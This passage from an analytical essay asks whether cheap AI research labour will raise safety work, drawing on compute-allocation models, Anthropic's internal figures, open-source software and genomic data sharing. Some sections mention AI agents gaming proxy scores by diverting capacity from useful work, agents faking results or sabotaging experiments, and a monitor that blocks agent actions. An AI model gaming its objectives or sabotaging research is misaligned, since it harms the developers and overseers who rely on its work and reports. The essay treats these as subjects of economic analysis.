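arXiv's moderators mainly check whether a paper is on topic and meets basic scholarly standards, not whether its findings are true. Its difficulties are therefore evidence that even light checking can run short, and checking a safety result properly takes far longer. On the other hand, the limit does not stop safety research from reaching readers. A company can post its agents' papers on its own website, as Anthropic does with much of its work. What readers lose is a shared filter, and each of them then has to decide alone which of several hundred papers to trust.

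### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematics is the strongest counterexample to the idea that checking must always take a lot of expert time. An agent can write a proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean can confirm that every step follows from the rules. This usually takes little computing and no expert time, so machines could check even a million proofs. The worry about shared blind spots hardly applies either, because the part of the program that checks the steps is small and fixed, and a persuasive argument has no effect on it. Catalini and colleagues themselves class mathematical proofs as "easy verification".

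The theorem still has to state what the developer wants. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts lists, along with a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The developer also needs to require that the output contain the same items as the input. The checker can't detect the omission, since the proof correctly establishes what the developer asked for.

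Safety properties are harder to state. A developer might want a proof that an agent cannot send files out of its test environment. The proof would be about a mathematical description of that environment, so if the description leaves out a network connection, files could still get out even though the proof is correct. Properties such as honesty have no agreed formal definition, so researchers have to rely on tests, and people must still decide what to test for. The automated audit in Anthropic's August study could score thousands of training runs cheaply, but only on the ten failures that people had chosen.

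Agents could also help with this by searching for absurd programs that satisfy a specification, such as one that returns an empty list, and showing them to the developer. A person would still have to decide which ones matter, but that takes less time than finding them.

Formal proof therefore replaces a cost for every result with a cost for every specification. If experts charge $20,000 to write and examine a specification for a secure test environment, the cost per environment is $20,000 if it is used once and $20 if it is used for 1,000 environments. A saving that large depends on developers sharing the specification. A developer with only five environments would pay $4,000 for each, and would have little reason to spend more to make the specification suitable for others.

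## What developers do with cheaper research

The argument that cheap research closes the gap also depends on enough of the new capacity going to publicly valuable safety work, but the same agents can do capability research. The leading developers have the best agents and much of the computing power, so how they divide their research between safety and capability matters a lot.

### Splitting the chips

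Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of computing for research and uses *x* units on capability and *y* units on safety. Its gain is

T·V_c·x^α + T·β·V_s·y^α

Here V_c sets the value of capability work to the developer, V_s sets the value of safety work to everyone, and β is the share of safety work's value that the developer captures. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly returns diminish. *T* is the amount of research the developer gets from its computing, and it rises as research labour becomes cheaper or better.

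The developer has the best split when moving a unit of computing from one use to the other would gain it nothing:

α·T·V_c·x^(α−1) = α·T·β·V_s·y^(α−1)

*T* is on both sides and cancels, which leaves

y/x = (β·V_s/V_c)^(1/(1−α))

The productivity of labour therefore has no effect on the split. If α is ½ and β·V_s/V_c is 0.1, safety gets one unit of computing for every hundred that go to capability.

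The absolute amount of safety work still rises. If agents make research ten times as productive, the one unit of computing spent on safety yields ten times as much safety research. But the loss from a bad split grows too. Suppose V_c and V_s are both 1, society values capability work as much as the developer does, and there are 101 units of computing. The developer's split produces a total value of 11, while an equal split would produce 14.2. When productivity doubles, both totals double, so the loss rises from 3.2 to 6.4.

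Other companies copy capability ideas as well. If the developer captured a tenth of the value of each kind of work, it would do too little research overall but would divide it efficiently. The mix is wrong only if the developer captures a smaller share of the value of safety work than of capability work. If α is ½ and the safety share is half the capability share, the ratio of safety to capability work is a quarter of the efficient ratio.

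*T* cancels because agents are assumed to help both kinds of work equally. If agents doubled the productivity of capability work alone, the ratio in the example would fall from 1:100 to 1:400. Chen and colleagues gave a reason to expect agents to help capability work more, since feedback is often easier to get there.

The opposite could also happen, because safety work may use more labour and less computing than capability work. Suppose the two kinds of work cost the same per unit, but computing makes up 80 per cent of the cost of capability work and only 20 per cent of the cost of safety work. If the price of labour drops by 90 per cent and each unit of work still uses the same amounts of labour and computing, capability work becomes 18 per cent cheaper and safety work 72 per cent cheaper. A developer dividing a budget of money between them would then do 8.6 units of safety work, instead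 of one, for every hundred of capability work. This is the best theoretical argument that cheap labour shifts the balance towards safety.

The research budget may also grow. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a developer has a strong incentive to give them more computing power. In one version of the argument, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, so doubling effective labour raises the value of an extra chip by 46 per cent. Safety researchers could benefit even if their share stays the same, because they would get twice as many chips if the developer doubled its research computing.

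### One company's figures for one week

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it allocates computing. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives many of the details. Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. It did none of the measured work with full autonomy. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and Claude models investigated and graded them, so the figures are partly Claude's ratings of its own contribution.

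Anthropic estimated that safety research used about 6 per cent of its computing for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July. Within the research that AI carried out, the share was about 12 per cent.

Anthropic considers these shares conservative because they leave out work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the computing that runs its safety classifiers, which screen for misuse. It also notes that safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model, so the share of computing does not measure the share of effort. However, Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic regards computing as one of the inputs that outsiders can most easily verify.

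In the allocation model with α at ½, a 6 per cent share implies that β·V_s/V_c is about 0.25. Anthropic would then be acting as if safety work were worth a quarter as much to it as capability work. We can't tell from this figure whether the company captures a small part of a large benefit or most of a small one. There is a serious shortfall only in the first case.

The 12 per cent figure may mean that Anthropic directs its agents towards safety more than it does the rest of its research, or only that large capability experiments use so much computing that they pull down safety's share of the total. To test whether cheap labour changes the split, we would need the same figures from before and after the labour became cheap, but Anthropic has released figures for only one week. No other leading developer appears to have published a comparable split. Cunningham and colleagues count the division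 of research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI models as one of the biggest unknowns in the field and ask companies to disclose it, but that disclosure would not separate safety spending from capability spending.

### When the need for safety grows

Cheaper capability research leads to more capable systems, which people use more widely and trust with more important work. This may make safety research more valuable. In the constant-elasticity model, the welfare loss is proportional to A^ε·c^(1−ε), so it grows with *A*, the value of research to each party.

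The earlier example had 100 parties and an elasticity of 0.5. At the original cost, the parties bought one unit of research and the loss was 81. The table shows what happens when the cost falls a hundredfold and the value of safety research rises by various amounts.

| Rise in the value of safety research | Amount bought | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8.1 |
| Tenfold | 32 | 26 |
| Hundredfold | 100 | 81 |
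| Thousandfold | 316 | 256 |

In the third row, the parties buy a hundred times as much safety research as they did originally, but the loss is unchanged. At this elasticity, the loss shrinks only if the cost falls by a larger factor than the value of safety research rises. At an elasticity of 1, a lower cost does not offset any of the rise in value.

Nobody has measured *A*, but Anthropic's oversight figures show one way it can rise. The company's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and a monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or more than 20,000 actions. Some of these were probably false alarms. If the agents' activity grew tenfold and the rate stayed the same, the system would block more than 200,000 actions a month, and each could do more damage if the agents had more important jobs. A second system already flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further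 checks, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority.

The rate could also fall. More capable models may misunderstand instructions less often, which would make some kinds of safety research less valuable. *A* would more plausibly rise for failures whose damage depends on what a system can do, such as carrying out a cyberattack.

### The case that safety sells

So far, we have assumed that the value of safety work to the developer is fixed. But customers may refuse to buy a powerful system that they can't trust. In that case, capability work makes safety work more profitable, and a developer that cares only about money will do more of both.

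Tsoy gives a mathematical version of this argument. The provider of an AI model invests in safety even if accidents damage only its customers' reputations, because it can charge them higher access fees for a safer model. The provider also tends to do more safety training as the market grows and as training gets cheaper. Its safety work benefits every customer at once, so a provider with enough customers can do so much that the customers stop doing their own.

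In this model, competition can lead the firms that buy the AI model to spend more on safety than is best for the industry as a whole, but it also reduces their profits and therefore how much they can gain from safety. The provider may still do too little on safety, though it does more when it charges by subscription than by the token, because token fees discourage customers from using the AI model.

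Avoidable accidents can increase even when firms do more safety training. Suppose that firms do some of the training themselves and that doubling the training halves the avoidable accident rate. Tsoy's formulas then imply that a market ten times as large gets 3.2 times as much safety training. The avoidable accident rate per use falls by a factor of 3.2, but the model is used ten times as often, so the total number of these accidents rises 3.2-fold. A tenfold fall in the cost of training would bring the total back to its original level. Tsoy's main measure of welfare also leaves out harm to consumers, so a level of safety that is excessive for the industry may not be excessive for the public.

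The case for commercial safety work becomes much stronger if a product has no value without it. Suppose the developer's gain is not a sum but a product:

V·x^a·y^b

The best ratio of safety computing to capability computing is then *b*/*a*. If both exponents are ½, safety gets half the computing, compared with about 1 per cent in the earlier example. If *b* is only 0.1 and *a* is still ½, safety gets a sixth. Labour productivity again has no effect on the split.

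Some of what developers do fits this version. OpenAI shelved a model in September after it did poorly in safety tests, so for a time the company's investment in that model's capabilities produced no sales. Developers also increasingly use their own models. When Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's research, an agent that fakes a result or sabotages an experiment directly harms Anthropic, which gives the company a private reason to fix the fault. That reason should become stronger as agents do more of the research.

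This argument is convincing for safety work on failures that buyers or the developer itself will notice, some of which are serious. It is weaker for harms that fall on outsiders. Suppose more capable systems make safety research ten times as valuable to society, but the entire increase comes from protecting people who are not customers. V_s rises tenfold and β falls to a tenth of its former value, so β·V_s and the developer's split stay the same.

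### When capacity is worth more to its owner than to society

A safety shortfall can also arise because capability work is too attractive. Pinter (2026) examines this possibility in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, using a model of a whole economy. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, but the views in the paper are the author's own.

Firms in the model give computing capacity to AI agents whose objective combines the firm's profit with a proxy score, such as a test result that an agent can improve without doing the job the test was meant to measure. An agent can divert some capacity from useful work to raising the score. The more capacity agents divert in total, the more likely a shared disaster is to destroy part of the economy's output.

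Market prices limit how much capacity agents divert from useful work. When agents everywhere do less of that work, firms need fewer employees and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining AI work more profitable, so agents that give some weight to profit have a reason to return to useful work. But the risk of a disaster weakens this limit, because a disaster would reduce profits and leave the proxy scores unchanged. In one numerical example, the same economy can settle with agents diverting about 3 per cent of their capacity or about 87 per cent, depending on what they expect other agents to do.

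A firm that installs more capacity anticipates what its own agent will do with it. It ignores three effects of all firms expanding together:

- Wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and encourages diversion.
- A disaster becomes more likely, which makes profit less attractive relative to the proxy score and encourages still more diversion.
- The disaster itself, if it happens, harms everyone.

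All three make the social return to capacity lower than the private return, whereas the social return to safety research is higher than the private one. In Pinter's illustration, the last unit of capacity that firms install is worth 0.200 units of welfare to its owner and 0.141 to society. Firms install 1 unit, although 0.86 would be best for society.

Capacity differs from capability research, but if the same proportions applied to both, using the social value of capability work instead of the developer's would double the efficient ratio of safety to capability work in the allocation model with α at ½. This distortion would exist even if the developer captured the full value of its safety work.

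The result can reverse when there are two industries. Suppose one makes devices, the other makes software, and buyers want them together. If the device makers install more AI capacity and produce more, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. Agents in the software industry then have more to gain from useful work. Diversion in the software industry can fall by more than it rises among the device makers, and the social return to the device makers' capacity is then higher than the private return. This cannot happen if buyers can easily replace one product with the other.

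Pinter also lets firms pay for verification that makes diversion less attractive to their agents. More verification by every firm does not always improve welfare, because the extra useful work raises wages, which restores some of the incentive to divert. A small shift of spending from capacity to verification can help if firms make it together. A firm acting alone would bear the cost, while most of the benefit from lower risk would go to others.

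The size of these effects is unknown. Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible values, and their central estimates implied little diversion and hardly any amplification from shared risk at present. This is weak evidence, and Pinter treats it as exploratory.

### Requiring a minimum share

If developers would choose too little safety work whatever labour costs, a government could set the split directly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a minimum share of computing for safety, which outside auditors would enforce and the government would adjust as AI capabilities changed. In the earlier example with 101 units of computing, a minimum of 20 per cent would raise the total value from 11 to 13.5, recovering about three-quarters of the loss.

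Auditors would have to know which work counts as safety, and much research serves both safety and capabilities. To address this, the AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish all the code and results from the required share of computing, with limited exceptions. A company would then gain little by using that computing for capability work, since its rivals could read the results.

Measuring the split is difficult too. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every use of their chips and disclose how much goes to capabilities. They think determined cheating would defeat the basic method, but that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all computing, the error could be as large as all the computing a developer uses for safety. A rule about computing also does not guarantee useful research.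 A developer could meet it with large, uninformative experiments, although outsiders could at least see that in the published results.

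## Whether cheap work is shared: the case of open-source software

The argument from cheap research assumes that companies will choose to publish their results even if no rule requires it. Open-source software is a good test of this assumption because its developers let anyone use, copy and change their code for free, and AI has already made code much cheaper to write.

Someone who writes a tool for her own use benefits from it straight away, but to release it she also has to write instructions, answer strangers' questions, fix the faults they report and keep the tool working as other software changes. Making the code cheaper to write does not cover the cost of this extra work. In *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party*, Stenberg of the curl project says that writing code the first time was never the problem for any project, and that the challenge is maintaining it.

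### A model of building and releasing

In January 2026 the economist Miklós Koren, with Békés, Hinz and Lohmann, published a model of how AI affects the decision to release. It concerns *vibe coding*, in which a person describes a program and an AI agent writes it, choosing open-source packages to build on. The person may never look at those packages' websites. The model has four steps:

1. A developer pays to build a package. Good existing packages make this cheaper.
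2. The developer learns how good the package is. Most are mediocre and a few are excellent.
3. Releasing the package costs a further fixed sum. Each user brings the author some reward, such as a donation, a job offer or the sale of a related product, and better packages attract more users. The developer releases the package if the reward covers the cost of releasing it.
4. Developers keep entering until the expected gain from releasing a package only just covers the cost of building one.

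With the values that Koren and colleagues prefer, the average released package earns twice what it cost to release, so

packages released = total reward from users / (2 × cost of releasing one)

If users bring developers $20 million in total and each release costs $10,000, developers release 1,000 packages. This number does not depend on the cost of building a package. When building gets cheaper, developers build more packages, but these compete for the same users, so a package has to be better to earn back its release cost. The two effects cancel exactly only because of how the model assumes quality is distributed.

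In the benchmark case, developers use AI but everyone else still uses packages directly. If the AI tools are good enough to eventually attract 70 per cent of users, the formulas imply that developers build 16 per cent more packages. They still release 1,000, but average quality and users' welfare each rise by about 5 per cent.

The result changes when users switch to AI as well and authors earn only from direct contact. If 70 per cent of users switch, the total reward drops to $6 million and developers release 300 packages. Users' welfare becomes

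(1 − v)^[(1/σ − 1/θ) · γ/(γ − β)]

times its original level. Here *v* is the share of users who switch, σ is how readily people swap one package for another, and θ is how readily they swap direct use for AI. The other two values describe the spread of quality (γ = 3) and how much new software relies on existing software (β = ⅓). With σ at 1.5 and θ at 3, welfare falls by 36 per cent, although AI makes each remaining package about 50 per cent more useful.

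The number of packages released falls whenever anyone switches to AI. Welfare also falls if θ exceeds σ, because people then take up AI even though it helps them only a little, and they miss the packages that disappear. Koren and colleagues think this condition is plausible, but they had no direct estimate of σ for open-source software and used one from a study of video games.

Authors with other income are less exposed. If AI users contribute nothing, authors would need to get about 84 per cent of their income from sources such as grants and sponsorship for as many developers to keep building as before. Koren and colleagues consider this demanding. However, they also cite a survey that puts organisations' contributions to open-source software at $7.7 billion a year, mostly in employees' time. Those employees' salaries do not depend directly on how many people read the software's instructions.

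The model also holds the cost of releasing constant. If agents cut that cost by 70 per cent too, the formula gives 1,000 packages again. The number of packages therefore depends heavily on whether agents can take over maintenance as well as writing.

### Tailwind and Stack Overflow

Tailwind is a free framework for designing web pages. The company behind it, Tailwind Labs, sells ready-made designs to people who discover them while reading the free documentation. In January 2026 its head, Adam Wathan, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that Tailwind was growing faster than ever. Yet visits to the documentation had dropped by about 40 per cent since early 2023, and revenue was down by nearly 80 per cent. According to The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning*, the company laid off three of its four engineers.

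This looks like the model's mechanism at work, but lost visits probably explain only part of the damage. If revenue had simply followed visits, it would have fallen by 40 per cent. TBPN Digest's *Tailwind CSS lays off team* (2026) offers another explanation, that AI agents now generate the kind of designs the company sold. This is ordinary competition, and it would have hurt the company even if it had given nothing away. We cannot separate the two causes from one company's accounts. FAUN.dev's *Tailwind CSS lays off 75% of its engineering team* reports that, two days after the layoffs, the web company Vercel announced it would sponsor Tailwind, so some of the lost reward may return in a form that does not depend on visits.

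Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions in public, has shrunk even more. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, count 986 new questions in September 2026, compared with about 113,000 a month in 2022. They also cite a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, which found that activity fell relative to comparison forums after ChatGPT's release. That is good evidence that AI contributed, although the number of questions had already fallen by 37 per cent between 2017 and 2022. A programmer who asks an AI instead leaves no public answer for the next person. But the decline in public questions does not show that authors have stopped releasing software.

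### More packages, but fewer finished ones than the code suggests

So far, programmers are releasing more software. Malo and colleagues compared the growth of package registries, the public libraries from which programmers download code, before and after coding agents arrived in February 2025. Annual growth in new packages rose from 1 to 23 per cent on the main Python registry and from 19 to 123 per cent on the main registry for the language Rust. On the Python registry, growth also rose among packages that had a second release within 90 days, so one-off uploads do not explain all of the increase. Downloads grew faster too.

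Neither case in the model predicts this increase, but a lower cost of releasing would lead to one. Spam or changes in registry policy could also have contributed. The timing doesn't fit perfectly, since the best-fitting date for the change in Python is August 2024, before the agents arrived.

A count of packages doesn't show whether anyone will finish or maintain them. In autumn 2026 the Craft project released free imitations of 12 commercial programs, including Photoshop and Excel. Malo and colleagues found that the project had grown to 2.6 million lines of code within 12 days, and that at least 61 per cent of the recorded changes credited an AI tool. According to the project's own roadmaps, the typical program is about half ready for real work.

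Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much extra code turns into finished software. Using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the code-sharing site, they compared people who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of automatic code completion, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

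| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 per cent, while releases rose by 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps people still perform, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. If these two inputs have equal weight and human effort stays fixed, even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 26 per cent.

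The researchers also examined four app marketplaces. New apps had become more common overall since mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. People may not want the extra apps, or may not have found them yet. This result may not apply to open-source packages, whose downloads have been growing faster.

Other estimates of AI's effect on coding are lower. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), published in *Science*, estimates that AI raised code contributions by 3.6 per cent when it wrote 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) finds that activity rose briefly and then declined in projects that adopted coding agents. In Demirer and colleagues' data, by contrast, the gains lasted at least 30 weeks. Part of the disagreement may come from whether a study follows developers or projects,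 since a developer can stay productive while moving from one project to another.

Releasing a project also exposes its maintainers to work that other people can produce with little effort. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied 294 widely used projects, which in 2025 received about 27,000 (7 per cent) more pull requests than earlier trends implied. The share that maintainers accepted was only 1 per cent lower than expected overall, but 18 per cent lower for people who contributed only once. The study had no comparison group of projects unaffected by AI, so other changes that year could have contributed to these results.

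Some projects now accept contributions by invitation only. Curl stopped paying for reports of security flaws after the share of valid reports fell from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty. Afroz and colleagues worry that such defences save maintainers' time now but shut out the newcomers who would eventually replace them. Still, *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) mentions an earlier review of 118 projects' AI policies, most of which favoured using AI. But sorting good contributions from bad adds to the work of keeping a project open, which could cancel out what agents save on writing instructions and fixing faults.

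### Where safety research is similar

Tailwind's problem hardly arises for safety researchers, who rarely earn money from website visitors. Most draw a salary or work on a grant, and are paid the same whether a colleague reads the paper or an agent applies the method without anyone reading it. Many funders also require publication, much as genome funders required laboratories to release data.

Researchers' reputations are more exposed. A published study helps its author get a job or the next grant because it shows what the author can do, and it shows less if an agent could have done the work. Open-source contributors already face this problem. Afroz and colleagues quote maintainers who suspect people of using AI to pad their CVs with contributions. An agent might also find a published safety method and apply it inside a company without anyone citing the study, as a vibe coder uses a package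 without visiting its website. The software studies do not measure how much this would discourage publication, so any estimate is a guess.

The cost of release matters for research too. On the earlier estimate, agents can find a high-scoring training method for $1,000 to $2,000. If a researcher then spends ten hours at $150 an hour checking the write-up and preparing the code for others, release adds $1,500, about as much as finding the method. If finding it became ten times cheaper, release would account for most of the total cost. A funder that requires publication should budget for this work, or it may get hundreds of reports that nobody can use.

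A written finding needs less upkeep than a program, because the description of a training method does not stop working when other software changes. But much safety research also produces software, such as automated tests for deception, which someone has to update as models change. A publication requirement does not fund those updates after the grant ends.

A more important difference is that, while developers in the model keep back their worst packages because too few people would use them to justify a release, an AI company may keep back its best findings, especially if a safety method also makes its AI more capable. But a company can also gain when rivals copy its safety methods, since a rival's accident could hurt the whole industry. Neither motive depends on how many people visit the company's website, so the evidence from open-source software does little to show which will prevail.

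Cheap research also makes secrecy less harmful, because others can rediscover what a company withholds. Something similar is happening with software: in a McKinsey survey that Malo and colleagues cite, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had at least once decided against buying software because coding agents let it build what it needed in-house. If ten developers each spent $1,500 finding the same safety method, they would waste $13,500 between them, but all ten would have it. Rediscovery works for methods that agents can find with small, freely available models, but not when the search needs a closed model's weights, and it quickly becomes expensive when each experiment costs $63,000.

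## What happened to public genomic data when sequencing became cheap

Genome sequencing provides a longer record of what happens when a research input becomes cheap. Sequencing means reading the order of the four kinds of chemical unit, or bases, in DNA, and a human genome has about three billion bases. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen more than 100,000-fold since 2001, and researchers can now use far more genomic data. But genome laboratories began sharing their data while sequencing was still extremely expensive, because their funders expected it. The fall in cost therefore doesn't explain why sharing began, which makes this record weaker support for the argument from cheap research.

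### What the price of a genome includes

Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked costs at the sequencing centres it funds. The table shows selected dates from the series in Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand's *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*. The last column shows what a genome would have cost if sequencing had improved only as fast as computer chips, whose power doubles about every two years.

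| Date | Cost per genome | At the pace of computer chips |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95,263,072 | $95,263,072 |
| October 2007 | $7,147,571 | $11,907,884 |
| October 2011 | $7,743 | $2,976,971 |
| October 2015 | $1,245 | $744,243 |
| May 2019 | $606 | $221,265 |
| May 2022 | $525 | $78,229 |

The cost of sequencing fell about 180,000-fold in all. It fell more than 900-fold in the four years after October 2007, when the centres switched to a new generation of machines. Between May 2019 and May 2022 it fell by only 13 per cent.

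The series stops in 2022, and later figures come from companies. Front Line Genomics reports that Illumina, the largest maker of sequencing machines, claimed a cost of $200 per genome in 2024. The Scientist's *High-Throughput and Cost-Effective Sequencing Takes Center Stage* reports that a competitor, Ultima Genomics, entered the market with a $100 genome and cut that to $80 a year later. Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a $60 genome in October. Members of the public pay much more. Human Longevity (2026) began selling clinical-grade sequencing to anyone for $599 in August.

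These prices are hard to compare with the official series. NHGRI notes that a price can be above or below cost, and that companies often don't reveal what they have counted. A manufacturer's $60 price may leave out labour and equipment that the official figures include, while a retailer has to handle samples and report results to customers.

The official figures leave out quality control, computer equipment and nearly all analysis, including finding and interpreting a person's genetic variants. Since 2008 they have also covered only sequencing that relies on an existing *reference genome*. Laboratories can match fragments of a new person's DNA to the reference, which is much easier than assembling them without one. NHGRI estimates that producing the first reference cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Public money paid for it and later laboratories used it for free, which explains part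 of the later fall in cost.

In 2001 there were two draft human genomes, one from a public project and one from a company called Celera. UK Biobank, a British health database, now has about 500,000. The number of genomes has risen at least 250,000-fold while the cost of sequencing one fell 180,000-fold. Taken literally, this implies a price elasticity slightly above 1, where the welfare loss grows as research gets cheaper. But a genome is more useful when there are others to compare it with, so demand would probably have grown even at a constant cost. Governments and charities also paid for many of the genomes, so this elasticity does not measure how much companies would have bought for themselves.

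### A sharing rule from the expensive years

The public project was the Human Genome Project, an international effort that began in 1990. In 1996 the heads of its largest laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to post new sequences on an open website within 24 hours, an agreement known as the *Bermuda Principles*. The previous American policy had allowed six months. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, explains that funders enforced the agreement through grants, so a laboratory that held data back could expect it to count against its next application. The stated aim was to encourage research and maximise the benefit to society. The legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg has argued that the rule was also meant to discourage people from patenting genes.

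The laboratories shared their data because a few public and charitable funders paid for their work and could refuse to pay for more. The agreement came five years before the cost series begins, when the data had not yet become too cheap to sell. Celera soon charged drug companies millions of dollars for similar data.

### Two years of private control

The scientist Craig Venter launched Celera in 1998 to sequence the human genome within three years. The Human Genome Project then moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003 and planned an early draft, changes that many observers attributed to competition from Celera. Both published drafts in February 2001. Celera stopped sequencing the human genome after its draft, but the public project continued and had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft by 2003.

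Celera controlled the genes that nobody else had sequenced. Anyone could look at the data, and academics could use them for non-commercial research. But users could not pass the data on, and a firm that wanted to sell a product based on them had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5–15 million a year for access, and universities paid $7,500–15,000 per laboratory. The buyers knew that the same genes would be public by 2003 but, according to Venter, they "didn't want to wait for it".

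Celera is a good test of the idea that secrecy does little harm when others can rediscover what a company withholds, because rediscovery was certain and everyone knew roughly when it would happen. Williams examined whether Celera's control still reduced later research, using data on 27,882 genes, of which Celera held 1,682 for a time. For each gene, Williams counted papers on its links to diseases and other traits, and checked whether any laboratory offered a diagnostic test based on it.

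| | Celera's genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene, 2001–2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Share with a diagnostic test by 2009 | 3.0% | 5.4% |

If Celera's genes had led to papers and diagnostic tests at the same rate as the others, there would have been about 1,400 more papers and 40 more tests. This comparison probably overstates the harm, because part of the public project started with genes of known medical importance, which left Celera with less promising genes on average. When Williams adjusted for how much research each gene had attracted before 2001, the reduction in research and diagnostic tests was 20 to 30 per cent.

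Two other tests deal with this problem more directly, one of which follows the same genes over time. A gene attracted 0.11 fewer papers a year while Celera held it, a reduction of about 45 per cent relative to the average gene. The number of papers rose in the first year after a gene became public and stayed at the higher level. If researchers had been saving up papers until the restrictions ended, the rise would have been brief.

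The other test compares 1,047 of Celera's genes that became public in 2002 with 635 that became public in 2003. The amount of earlier research on a gene did not predict which group it fell into. After 2003, researchers published similar numbers of papers on the two groups each year, but scientists still knew less about the genes released later. Williams could not rule out that each extra year of Celera's control meant the permanent loss of a year's research.

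In theory, licences should have prevented this loss, since Celera and a firm with a valuable idea could both gain from a deal. Williams suggests that the timing of negotiations got in the way. Suppose a diagnostic test costs $3 million to develop and will bring in $5 million. If the firm negotiates only after spending the $3 million, the two sides bargain over the whole $5 million. A firm that expects to get half would lose $500,000, so it never starts. Agreeing on a licence in advance would avoid the problem, but Celera's licences usually seem to have come after development.

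Williams cites similar evidence from another field. Murray and colleagues found that citations to papers on certain genetically engineered mice rose by 20 to 40 per cent, compared with papers on other mice, after the chemical company DuPont's restrictions on those mice ended.

The results show that a promise of free access in two years is a poor substitute for access now. They do not show that the world would have been better off without Celera. If competition sped up the sequencing of the whole genome by a year or two, the benefit across all genes could easily outweigh a temporary restriction on 6 per cent of them.

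### Half a million volunteers

UK Biobank follows the health of 500,000 volunteers. Sequencing all their genomes cost £200 million, or £400 a genome, and took five years, according to Inside Precision Medicine. At the 2001 cost per genome, the same project would have cost about $48 trillion. The data set exists because sequencing became cheap, but who can use it depends on the agreement between UK Biobank and its funders.

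Wellcome Sanger Institute's *500,000 whole human genomes will be a game-changer for research* reports that public money paid for much of a pilot with 50,000 volunteers. The full project was funded by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes government research money, the charity Wellcome, and four drug companies: Amgen, AstraZeneca, GSK and Johnson & Johnson. The companies contributed about half of the £200 million in funding. UKRI's *World's largest genetic project unveils incredible new data* reports that in return they had nine months of exclusive access to the data.

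UK Biobank planned to give the companies about 125,000 genomes in May 2020 and release them to other approved researchers in March 2021. The first general release came in November 2021 instead and contained 200,000 genomes. The rest followed two years later.

The nine-month exclusive period was shorter than Celera's but stricter, because academics outside the group could not use the new genomes at all. Its effect on them depends on how long UK Biobank would have taken to find the money elsewhere. If the companies' money brought the project forward by two years, other researchers got the data 15 months sooner. If public funders would have filled the gap within six months, those researchers got it three months later. Pharmaphorum's *UK Biobank releases largest-ever genome sequencing dataset* reports that the companies also promised to publish summaries of their results, which saves others some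 expensive analysis.

Even now, the genomes are not public in the way that the Human Genome Project's data are. Researchers must apply for access and usually work on an online platform. One reason is that the data take up about 27.5 petabytes, which would take almost nine years to download at 100 megabytes a second. The more important reason is privacy. A volunteer's genome could identify its owner, and it is most useful when linked to that person's medical history. The reference genome combines DNA from several people and has no medical records attached, so anyone can post it online.

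The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds the US government's equivalent, All of Us, which aims to recruit at least a million people. By early 2025 the programme had made more than 400,000 genomes available to registered researchers, who analyse them on a secure platform. Here too, public funding came with a commitment to share data, and privacy limits how freely the programme can share it.

While the cost of sequencing fell, the terms of access to genomic data became more restrictive. In economic terms, the reference genome is a public good and UK Biobank's data are a club good, although qualified researchers from any country can get access.

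### What a variant means

Every genome differs from the reference in millions of places, and few of the differences matter to health. In 2010, geneticists worried that a $1,000 genome would need $100,000 of analysis. Diagnosing the first patients by whole-genome sequencing had taken large teams that included computational biologists, geneticists, pathologists, physicians and genetic counsellors. In 2011, sequencing a genome cost about $6,500, and the computing to list its variants cost little more than $100. But using the results to answer a research question could take months of further work and cost more than $100,000.

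In studies of routine hospital tests, however, sequencing accounted for most of the cost. *The complete costs of genome sequencing* examines a British National Health Service laboratory that processed 399 samples a year. A rare-disease case of three samples cost £7,050, and 68 to 72 per cent of that went on materials used up during sequencing. *Cost of exome analysis in patients with intellectual disability* examines a French test that reads only the protein-coding parts of genes, and puts sequencing at 88 per cent of the cost in 2018. Two earlier studies had put it at 74 and 78 per cent.

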